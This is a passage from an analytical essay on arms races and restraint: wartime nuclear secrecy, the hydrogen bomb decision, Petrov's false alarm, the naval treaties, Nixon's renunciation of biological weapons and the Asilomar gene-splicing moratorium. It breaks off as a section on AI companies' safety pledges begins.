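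German physicists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never got enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is uncertain, because the historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and rejected it as too expensive. The secrecy also misled allied scientists in Britain, who followed the French in choosing heavy water.

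Pegram had changed his mind because of the war. In June 1940, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The government had no part in this. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back their work, because they needed publications to make their names. In effect, these proposals offered protection to physicists whose careers would otherwise have suffered because of their caution.

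Stopping publication to protect a secret can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and guessed that the work had become secret. He wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union begin its own work.

### Racing an opponent who had stopped

Szilard also helped start the American bomb project. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The committee Roosevelt set up did very little. The United States became serious about building a bomb only in 1941, after a British report concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for one and that it could be ready within a few years.

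Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the German project, while the American Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak. One historian has argued that Heisenberg knew how to calculate the amount of uranium needed and hid this knowledge, while others think he got it wrong or never tried very hard to find out.

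McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that "false fear" of Hitler's plans had spurred Roosevelt's decision to pursue the bomb. The fear was mistaken but reasonable, because German scientists had discovered fission, their country was at war, and they too had stopped publishing. Even a 10 percent chance that Hitler would get the bomb first was a strong reason to begin. It was a much weaker reason to continue once the Allies could find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage.

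Four governments that knew much the same physics made decisions about an atomic bomb during the war. The United States and Britain chose to build one, the Soviet Union set up a small research project, and Germany held back. The war therefore did not force every country into a race, although the two that did less also had fewer resources to spare. But within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had made the bomb his highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet programme, most of them in mining and construction.

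### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

*Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes an essay in which Rotblat says he joined the project only to deter Hitler, a rationale he worked out gradually. At a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russian soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany, but he stayed until the end of the year.

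In his 1985 essay, Rotblat explained why other scientists who shared his concerns had stayed. The most common reason was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait until the war was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the fighting with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

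Only the last of his colleagues' reasons is clearly an effect of incentives. The scientists who hoped to save American lives had found a new purpose for the same work, and the curious ones wanted to finish something they enjoyed. His late recollections can't show how common each motive was, but official papers also show the aims expanding. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, were already recommending work on a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1944. They wanted it for the years after the war, when Germany would no longer be the enemy.

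Rotblat held to his intention, but he was easy to replace. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. The head of security at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, so his departure couldn't start an argument. Security agents had prepared a file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the accusation was false, but agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. A colleague with the same doubts would therefore have had no way of knowing that Rotblat shared them.

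### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work and had begun to discuss what would follow. On 11 June, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck warned in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries less willing to trust America in any later treaty. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

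Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, left it with Stimson's staff and attached a note objecting that it ignored the lives a quick victory would save. There is no good evidence that Stimson read the report. A panel of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer did consider a demonstration, and advised on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war.

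Szilard had already tried to reach the president in May. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through Compton to Groves, whose office kept it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. By then the order to bomb Japan was a week old, and Truman, who was abroad, almost certainly never saw the petition.

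The objections stopped one or two levels below the people with the power to act, as they had on the evening before the Challenger launch. Groves wanted the bomb used and controlled the only legal route to the president, since secrecy laws kept the scientists from going to the newspapers. But delivering the petition promptly might not have changed much, because Truman's senior advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. The scientists were also divided. When Compton polled 150 of them in Chicago, 46 percent chose the ambiguous option of a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use. Another 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily.

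### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, in which hydrogen atoms fuse. Adding fuel makes the bomb more powerful, with no natural limit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

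The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that an intensive effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should promise never to build the bomb, which "might become a weapon of genocide". They hoped this example would help to limit war, and thought America's atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite every country to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors.

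The same report recommended more atomic bombs for use on the battlefield, so the advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi favoured the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported work on it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949. These changes make the advice hard to explain by fixed character. A simple structural account doesn't fit either, because the Soviet test increased the pressure to build the weapon and these men then turned against it.

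The Commission itself split three to two against the Super. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) set out its members' views for Truman. Gordon Dean and Strauss, the two who favoured the weapon, suggested first approaching Moscow through secret diplomatic channels, then going ahead if this failed or seemed unlikely to work soon. Henry Smyth, a physicist who opposed the weapon, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed. In the memorandum, none of the thirteen advisers and commissioners recommended an all-out programme without at least considering an approach to the Soviets. But on 25 November Strauss wrote to Truman directly, urging him to order the weapon at the highest priority without approaching Moscow first.

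### Truman's decision

Truman appointed a committee of three: David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Johnson wanted to build the bomb, and Lilienthal opposed it. Acheson had misgivings, but he couldn't see why Stalin would hold back if America did, and Bundy notes that Oppenheimer and his allies never gave a solid reason to think he would. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a paper to Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. By 19 January 1950 Truman was telling people that their argument made good sense.

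The committee met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January. Two accounts of the meeting differ on what he said, but in both he had already decided. In one, he asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied, "In that case, we have no choice." In the other, from a page by Oxford University Press, he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?"

Truman correctly believed that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, which makes his decision different from Roosevelt's. Strauss argued that if America had waited for a Soviet test, it would not have had time to catch up. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes in detail and concluded that America would have had plenty of time, with a much larger stock of atomic bombs to protect it meanwhile. Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically. He thought no president could have survived the outcry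 from American voters and senators if the Soviets had succeeded first, whatever the true military danger.

Bundy's main criticism was that nobody offered Truman a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Without a test, neither side could be sure that its design worked. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic explosion from outside Soviet territory, so a ban could be checked without inspectors, whom Stalin would never have admitted. Bundy slightly overstated his point, because the Commission told Truman in one sentence of its memorandum that two advisers favoured a mutual pledge, and elsewhere in it that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. But nobody combined the two points into a proposal. The two advisers, Fermi and Rabi, did not lobby for their idea, and there is no record that anyone asked them to explain it.

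Secrecy made this sort of failure likely. George Kennan, one of the State Department's most senior advisers on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate began, so a newspaper leak in January made him hurry.

### What Stalin would have done

Bundy found no evidence that the Soviet government had hesitated, but he was writing before its archives opened. Holloway, who has used them, told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet scientists had been studying hydrogen bombs seriously since 1948, partly with information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. In the summer of 1949 they recommended going ahead. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme, was preoccupied with the first atomic test, and nothing happened until five months after it succeeded, when Truman announced his decision. Beria then immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin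 signed them before the end of February.

Truman's announcement clearly speeded up the Soviet programme, and Beria's covering letter gave the American weapon as the reason for building one. But the Soviet scientists had started without the announcement, so American restraint might only have delayed them. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway doubts that the Soviets would have matched such restraint, and a summary in Amok Dispatch gives Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality" as the reason. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also thought that Stalin would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both judgements suggest that the race was hard to avoid partly because of Stalin himself, and not only because of competitive pressure.

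### The proposal to postpone the first test

The Americans had a workable hydrogen bomb design by 1951 and planned to test it in the autumn of 1952. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, saw the time before the test as the last chance for a test ban. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May he proposed that the United States agree not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Since this required no inspections, it would also be an easy way to find out whether the Soviets kept their word.

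Bush took the idea to Acheson but never to Truman. Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much technical and political support. That same year the Pentagon was pressing for more speed, and Foster asked for a review of the whole effort in his memorandum *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Others suggested delaying the test until after the November presidential election, but Truman thought this would let politics affect national security. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the vote, and produced an explosion equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT.

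The United States could probably have detected a Soviet violation of a ban, but Moscow would have had to take American compliance largely on trust, a weakness Bush could not have known about. According to Holloway, Soviet leaders were not sure that the 1952 explosion had come from a hydrogen bomb, and they did not know how large it was. They only later began flights to collect radioactive debris from American tests. As in the models of firms that cannot see each other stop, a suspicious government would have had reason to keep developing the bomb.

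Even a short delay in the first American hydrogen bomb test might have mattered. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test. Nikita Khrushchev, who became party leader that September, said he couldn't sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons. The Soviets tested a smaller, more limited hydrogen weapon in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under a treaty that didn't require inspectors.

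### Momentum and choice

One argument for a structural explanation of these events is that scientists on both sides had similar motives. Sakharov wrote that he had worked on the Soviet bomb because he believed his country needed a deterrent and the world would be safer if more than one power had nuclear weapons. Rotblat joined the British project for a similar reason. Holloway adds that Soviet scientists felt the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built and used the bomb first. People with similar intentions were therefore working on both sides, and each side's work gave the other a reason to continue.

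The American system also discouraged dissent. In 1954 a government board recommended against renewing Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, dismissed that charge but held that government advisers should sincerely believe in having "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". This came close to officially selecting advisers for their agreement with the policy, since anyone who doubted it would be unfit to advise on it.

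The agency account emphasises a few determined people. An article from the Federation of American Scientists blames the physicist Edward Teller, who pushed for the hydrogen bomb at first out of intellectual interest and later for geopolitical reasons. Teller was essential to the final design, which he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, but he was easier to replace as an advocate. Strauss, Lawrence and the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee also argued for the bomb in 1949, and the Joint Chiefs eventually joined them, so Truman would probably have heard the case without Teller.

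The documents favour the structural account for the last year of the war, when the project continued as before despite losing its original reason and one of its scientists. They also suggest that both countries would have built hydrogen bombs eventually, at least while Stalin was alive. But they favour the agency account of when this happened and why neither government asked the other to hold back. In 1945 Teller told Fermi that scientists could delay the weapon by only a few years, which he meant as a reason not to try. But a delay of a few years would have lasted until after Stalin's death.

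### Stanislav Petrov's report

The physicists who objected had to persuade many other people before anything would change, whereas Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had only to decide what to report. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

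Petrov later said that a real attack would have involved many more missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He had not been certain that the alarm was false. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov believed that a different officer might well have reported an attack, because his colleagues were soldiers trained to follow instructions, while he had trained as an engineer. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm.

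Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. He could not launch missiles himself, and his warning would have gone to senior commanders and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch would have required confirmation from several systems, so no single person could have started or prevented a war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the danger had been much greater, because Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide and already feared a surprise attack. Much of the story depends on Petrov's memory, since it became public only in the 1990s.

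His report could have mattered even if the other safeguards were good. If a false warning had a 1 in 100 chance of getting past everyone above him and causing a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, then he removed that risk by stopping the warning.

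## Races that were limited: battleships, biological weapons and gene splicing

Vannevar Bush's proposal for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests never reached Stalin, so nobody knows how he would have answered. In the naval race before the First World War, a British minister made a similar offer to Germany three times in public, and Germany turned it down.

### Churchill's naval holiday

HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British navy in 1906, outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own, so other countries had a chance to catch up. Germany was already building a large fleet. Its navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three of Britain's, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). He hoped this would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. Britain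 built faster in response, and from 1908 to 1912 it launched 29 capital ships to Germany's 17.

In March 1912, five months after taking charge of the British navy, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" (Maurer, 2014). If Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop its own five. Neither side would have to sign anything, because each could see what the other was building. When Churchill repeated the offer in October 1913, he calculated that a year's pause would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million.

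A pause would also have preserved Britain's lead, which Tirpitz wanted to end. Tirpitz apparently preferred a race to mutual restraint, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance about British conduct could have won him over. The Germans had asked for a promise of British neutrality in a future European war when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, and Britain had refused. They also suspected a trick, and Churchill's motives were mixed. He needed to reassure members of his own party who hated naval spending, and he told a newspaper editor that steady building would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war".

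The German chancellor, the Foreign Office and two successive treasury secretaries all favoured building fewer ships, although they faced the same British fleet as Tirpitz. But Tirpitz could block any agreement, and the Kaiser backed him. By the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz thought that more ships would only help Churchill, but the Kaiser still asked for them. This supports the view that individual leaders' choices drove the race, although shipyards, newspapers and popular navy leagues in both countries would have punished any leader who gave way.

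### The Washington Treaty

After the war the United States, Britain and Japan began a new naval race. President Warren Harding wanted a big navy, but Senator William Borah led a revolt in Congress against paying for one, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other naval powers to Washington. He opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, some of them half built. Five countries signed a treaty in February 1922. Its text, published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), and a history by Naval Gazing (2018) give these limits on capital ships.

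| | Total tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 5 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 5 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 3 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The signatories also agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years, and to keep later replacements to 35,000 tons each. The exceptions came from bargaining over individual ships. Japan insisted on keeping the new *Mutsu*, so the Americans finished two similar battleships, and Britain, which had none under construction, got permission to build two new ones.

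Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's because a naval race without limits would have been worse for it. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 percent of its economic output. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would hold the Americans back too. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, so a Japanese fleet three-fifths the size of America's would be fairly safe in its own waters. Tirpitz had no comparable reason to accept second place, since nobody had offered him security in return.

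### Why battleships and not aeroplanes

The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it could work without them, using a model in which a state that has promised not to arm may do so secretly. In each period, cheating costs *k* and produces the new weapons with probability λ. If it doesn't, the other side still discovers the attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount for future payoffs, a deal can hold if

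[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

*S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the cheater can lose when the deal ends. *G* is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one that had only lost the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the type of weapon matters. Let *S* be 10, *G* be 20 and *k* be 0.5. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so suppose λ is 0.05 and τ is 0.5. The left side is 5.25 and the right side is 0.5, so the deal holds. A factory that makes airliners can switch to bombers quickly and quietly, so suppose λ is 0.4 and τ is 0.1. The left side is then 4.6 and the right side is 7.5, so the deal fails. If inspectors raised τ to 0.9 and learned nothing else, the left side would rise to 9.4 and the deal would hold.

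Coe and Vaynman found that British officials opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because it would expose how weak Britain's were. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France would not accept limits without inspection, so the powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

Their comparison of two Cold War negotiations supports the theory, because the rivals were the same in both. American and Soviet talks about freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos.

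### Cruisers, and the end of the treaties

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies were soon building cruisers to those limits. The treaty also allowed a limited tonnage of aircraft carriers, and the United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into carriers. Carriers proved more useful than battleships in the next war.

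Talks on limiting cruisers failed at Geneva in 1927. In 1930, when the Depression had left governments short of money, a conference in London agreed on limits. Naval Gazing (2019) gives the limits as 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The pause in building battleships continued to the end of 1936.

These limits split the Japanese navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how officers on the Naval General Staff fought the Navy Ministry's policy of limitation. Katō Tomosaburō, who had been able to overrule them, died in 1923. An extremist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London limits, and in 1933 and 1934 a new navy minister forced several pro-treaty admirals to retire. These retirements had a selection effect, leaving fewer senior officers who believed in restraint.

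In 1934 Japan's navy demanded a drastic revision of the limits, and the government backed it. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, treats this as a risky decision and explains it by relations between the navy and civilian leaders. Japan had also become isolated after its army seized Manchuria in 1931. On 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of the last conference. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they could win a new race. The limits lapsed at the end of the year, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

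The treaties held down spending on the largest warships for nearly 15 years. They did not prevent a war in the Pacific, and some of the restraint would probably have happened anyway, since Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships that Hughes gave up.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. A few months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did this without waiting for a Soviet promise.

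Nixon's officials argued that germs acted too slowly and unpredictably to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They left out that secret American field trials had shown germs could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that defence planners feared poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's announcement was meant to mislead those countries into thinking such weapons weren't worth having. Nixon also faced criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides in Vietnam. So the decision served American interests as well as humane ones, and the United States could make it at little risk because it had nuclear weapons.

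The restraint was real, though not quite complete. The army destroyed its stocks, but in 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders.

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for war. The convention has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

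Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their programme. Within about two years they had set up a network called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

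The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a weapon but keep the valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Satellites that could count missile silos couldn't show what was in a fermenter.

Inspections would have had their own difficulties, as they later did in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspectors. The sites they most wanted to see included his palaces and his bodyguards' offices, and opening these was dangerous for him while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United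 States invaded in 2003.

### Whether American restraint still helped

Nixon's decision survived pressure and was carried out at home, but ridding the world of germ weapons also required Soviet restraint. In some of the race models the danger depends only on whoever is ahead, but each germ weapons programme adds its own risk of leaks, thefts and misuse. If a programme has a 1 percent chance each year of a deadly escape, closing it removes about a 40 percent chance of at least one escape over fifty years, whatever anyone else does.

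The answer also depends on how rivals react. If closing one programme makes a rival's larger or more reckless, that extra danger counts against closing it. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so Nixon didn't cause it, but a Soviet general might have seen American withdrawal as an opportunity. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* discusses some of the decision's unintended consequences. But defectors recalled that many people in the programme assumed the Americans were cheating too. In that case the renunciation neither reassured nor tempted them, and a credible way to verify it might have removed one of their reasons for continuing.

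The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and that this harms its own security. The worry is reasonable for missiles or warships but weaker for germs, because an American stock of anthrax would have protected nobody in Sverdlovsk or New York, while vaccines and nuclear deterrence remained available. War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The Soviet violation was enormous, yet most countries have never built biological weapons, and those that do have to hide them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Nixon or the convention, because many of the countries without biological weapons may never have wanted them.

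### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and in 1971 he postponed the experiment.

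Concern spread at a conference in June 1973, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could assess them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed". That is probably true of open research, but nobody could check secret military laboratories, and Biopreparat was then being organised to apply the new genetics to germ weapons.

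About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the meeting was held to review the science of gene splicing and find ways to deal with its possible hazards. Some leading biologists wanted no rules at all. Lawyers then told the participants that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, which made them take the matter more seriously. The meeting agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

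Agreement became easier when Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, and others suggested using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Scientists could then do many experiments safely without the most expensive sealed rooms. Caution required less sacrifice, as it does in the race models where safety research speeds up.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. *Asilomar Conference* recounts that an advisory committee Berg's group had asked for helped to draft them. A university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants, so scientists who took precautions no longer had to fear that careless rivals would get ahead.

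### Why the moratorium held

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. Their main reward was publication, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the results or reveal the violation. The pause lasted only seven months and covered only some experiments. Little money was at stake. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) said there had "as yet been no practical application of the new techniques".

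Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Genentech was founded in 1976 to exploit the technique. By 1977 three groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe, and said they destroyed the results when they realised. A Harvard team had to take its experiments to a military laboratory in England to meet the rules. Genentech and its partners built the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines restricted less than natural human DNA, and won the race in 1978. The rivals had turned to what the rules still allowed, as navies had done with cruisers.

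By then most biologists thought the original fears were exaggerated, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines. James Watson came to regret signing Berg's letter. No known epidemic has come from this research, perhaps because the precautions worked, but more probably because most of the experiments were never very dangerous. So although Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can hold back, we can't learn much from it about how much harm this prevents.

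Critics also complain that the organisers kept biological warfare, the genetic alteration of human beings and the question of who should own the results off the agenda. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes those present as an "elite group", and almost all of them were scientists who wanted the work to continue. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, because residents felt that nobody had asked them. The organisers reply that four days were barely enough to settle laboratory safety. A wider agenda might have produced no agreement, but the field was left with no plan for the commercial race that followed.

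### The three cases compared

| | Battleships | Biological weapons | Gene splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of rivals** | Five navies, three of them large | Two superpowers and some smaller states | A small number of laboratories |
| **Value of defecting** | High, but only after years of building | Low for the United States, high in Soviet eyes | Scientific credit at first, then large profits |
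| **Ease of checking** | Easy without inspectors | Very hard | Easy in published research, impossible in secret work |
| **Who took the initiative** | Congress, then the US government | The US president and his officials | The researchers themselves |
| **How long restraint lasted** | Nearly 15 years | Since 1969 in the United States; never in the Soviet Union | Seven months, then gradually looser rules |

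In each case, those who first held back were in a strong enough position to do so. The United States could outbuild Japan, had nuclear weapons to replace its biological ones, and employed most of the leading gene splicers. Individuals still mattered, since a different Japanese minister might have rejected the naval ratio in 1922, and a more ambitious Berg might have gone ahead with his experiment. But good intentions lasted longest where rivals could see each other's restraint or where one side lost little by continuing alone.

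### What so few cases can prove

One success disproves the claim that rivals can never hold back, but it is almost no evidence of how often they do. If the true success rate were only 37 percent, three attempts picked at random would still all succeed about one time in twenty. The three cases here are famous examples rather than a random sample, and one of them half failed.

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 in *Enemies in Agreement*, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements often come when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict, because a government that had been sure its rival would cheat then has some reason to risk an agreement with strict monitoring. If she is right, timing is important, and a leader who notices such a moment could seek an agreement even with a hostile rival.

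Treaties are only one form of restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, and most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need checking.

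Maas points out that people remember failed treaties far better than weapons nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. The opposite error is to count every abandoned technology as an example of moral restraint, including those that were too expensive or didn't work. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

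AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, with an estimated value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The project has also studied human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Forgoing these trials may delay vaccines and lead to more deaths, so restraint isn't always good.

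Maas found that countries and companies gave up a technology more readily when it needed many years of work with no profit along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, he thought artificial intelligence had these features only weakly, if at all.

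## Charters and safety pledges of AI companies

Maas thought artificial intelligence had few of the features that help people give up a technology. Several AI companies nevertheless promised to hold back under certain conditions. In the Oxford race model, disaster would be much less likely if the leader kept such a promise, but the leader would be tempted to break it as soon as a rival moved ahead.

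A pledge restrains a company only while the company would lose more than it gains by breaking it. If breaking a pledge would cost $100 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill, a company will keep it when it could gain $50 million by breaking it, but probably not when it could gain $5 billion. AI companies made many of their pledges early, when keeping them meant giving up little. A board, court or regulator can increase what a company loses by breaking a pledge, but only if the wording makes clear when the company has broken it.

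### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In their press release, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they described their research as "free from financial obligations" and hoped this would help them focus on doing good.

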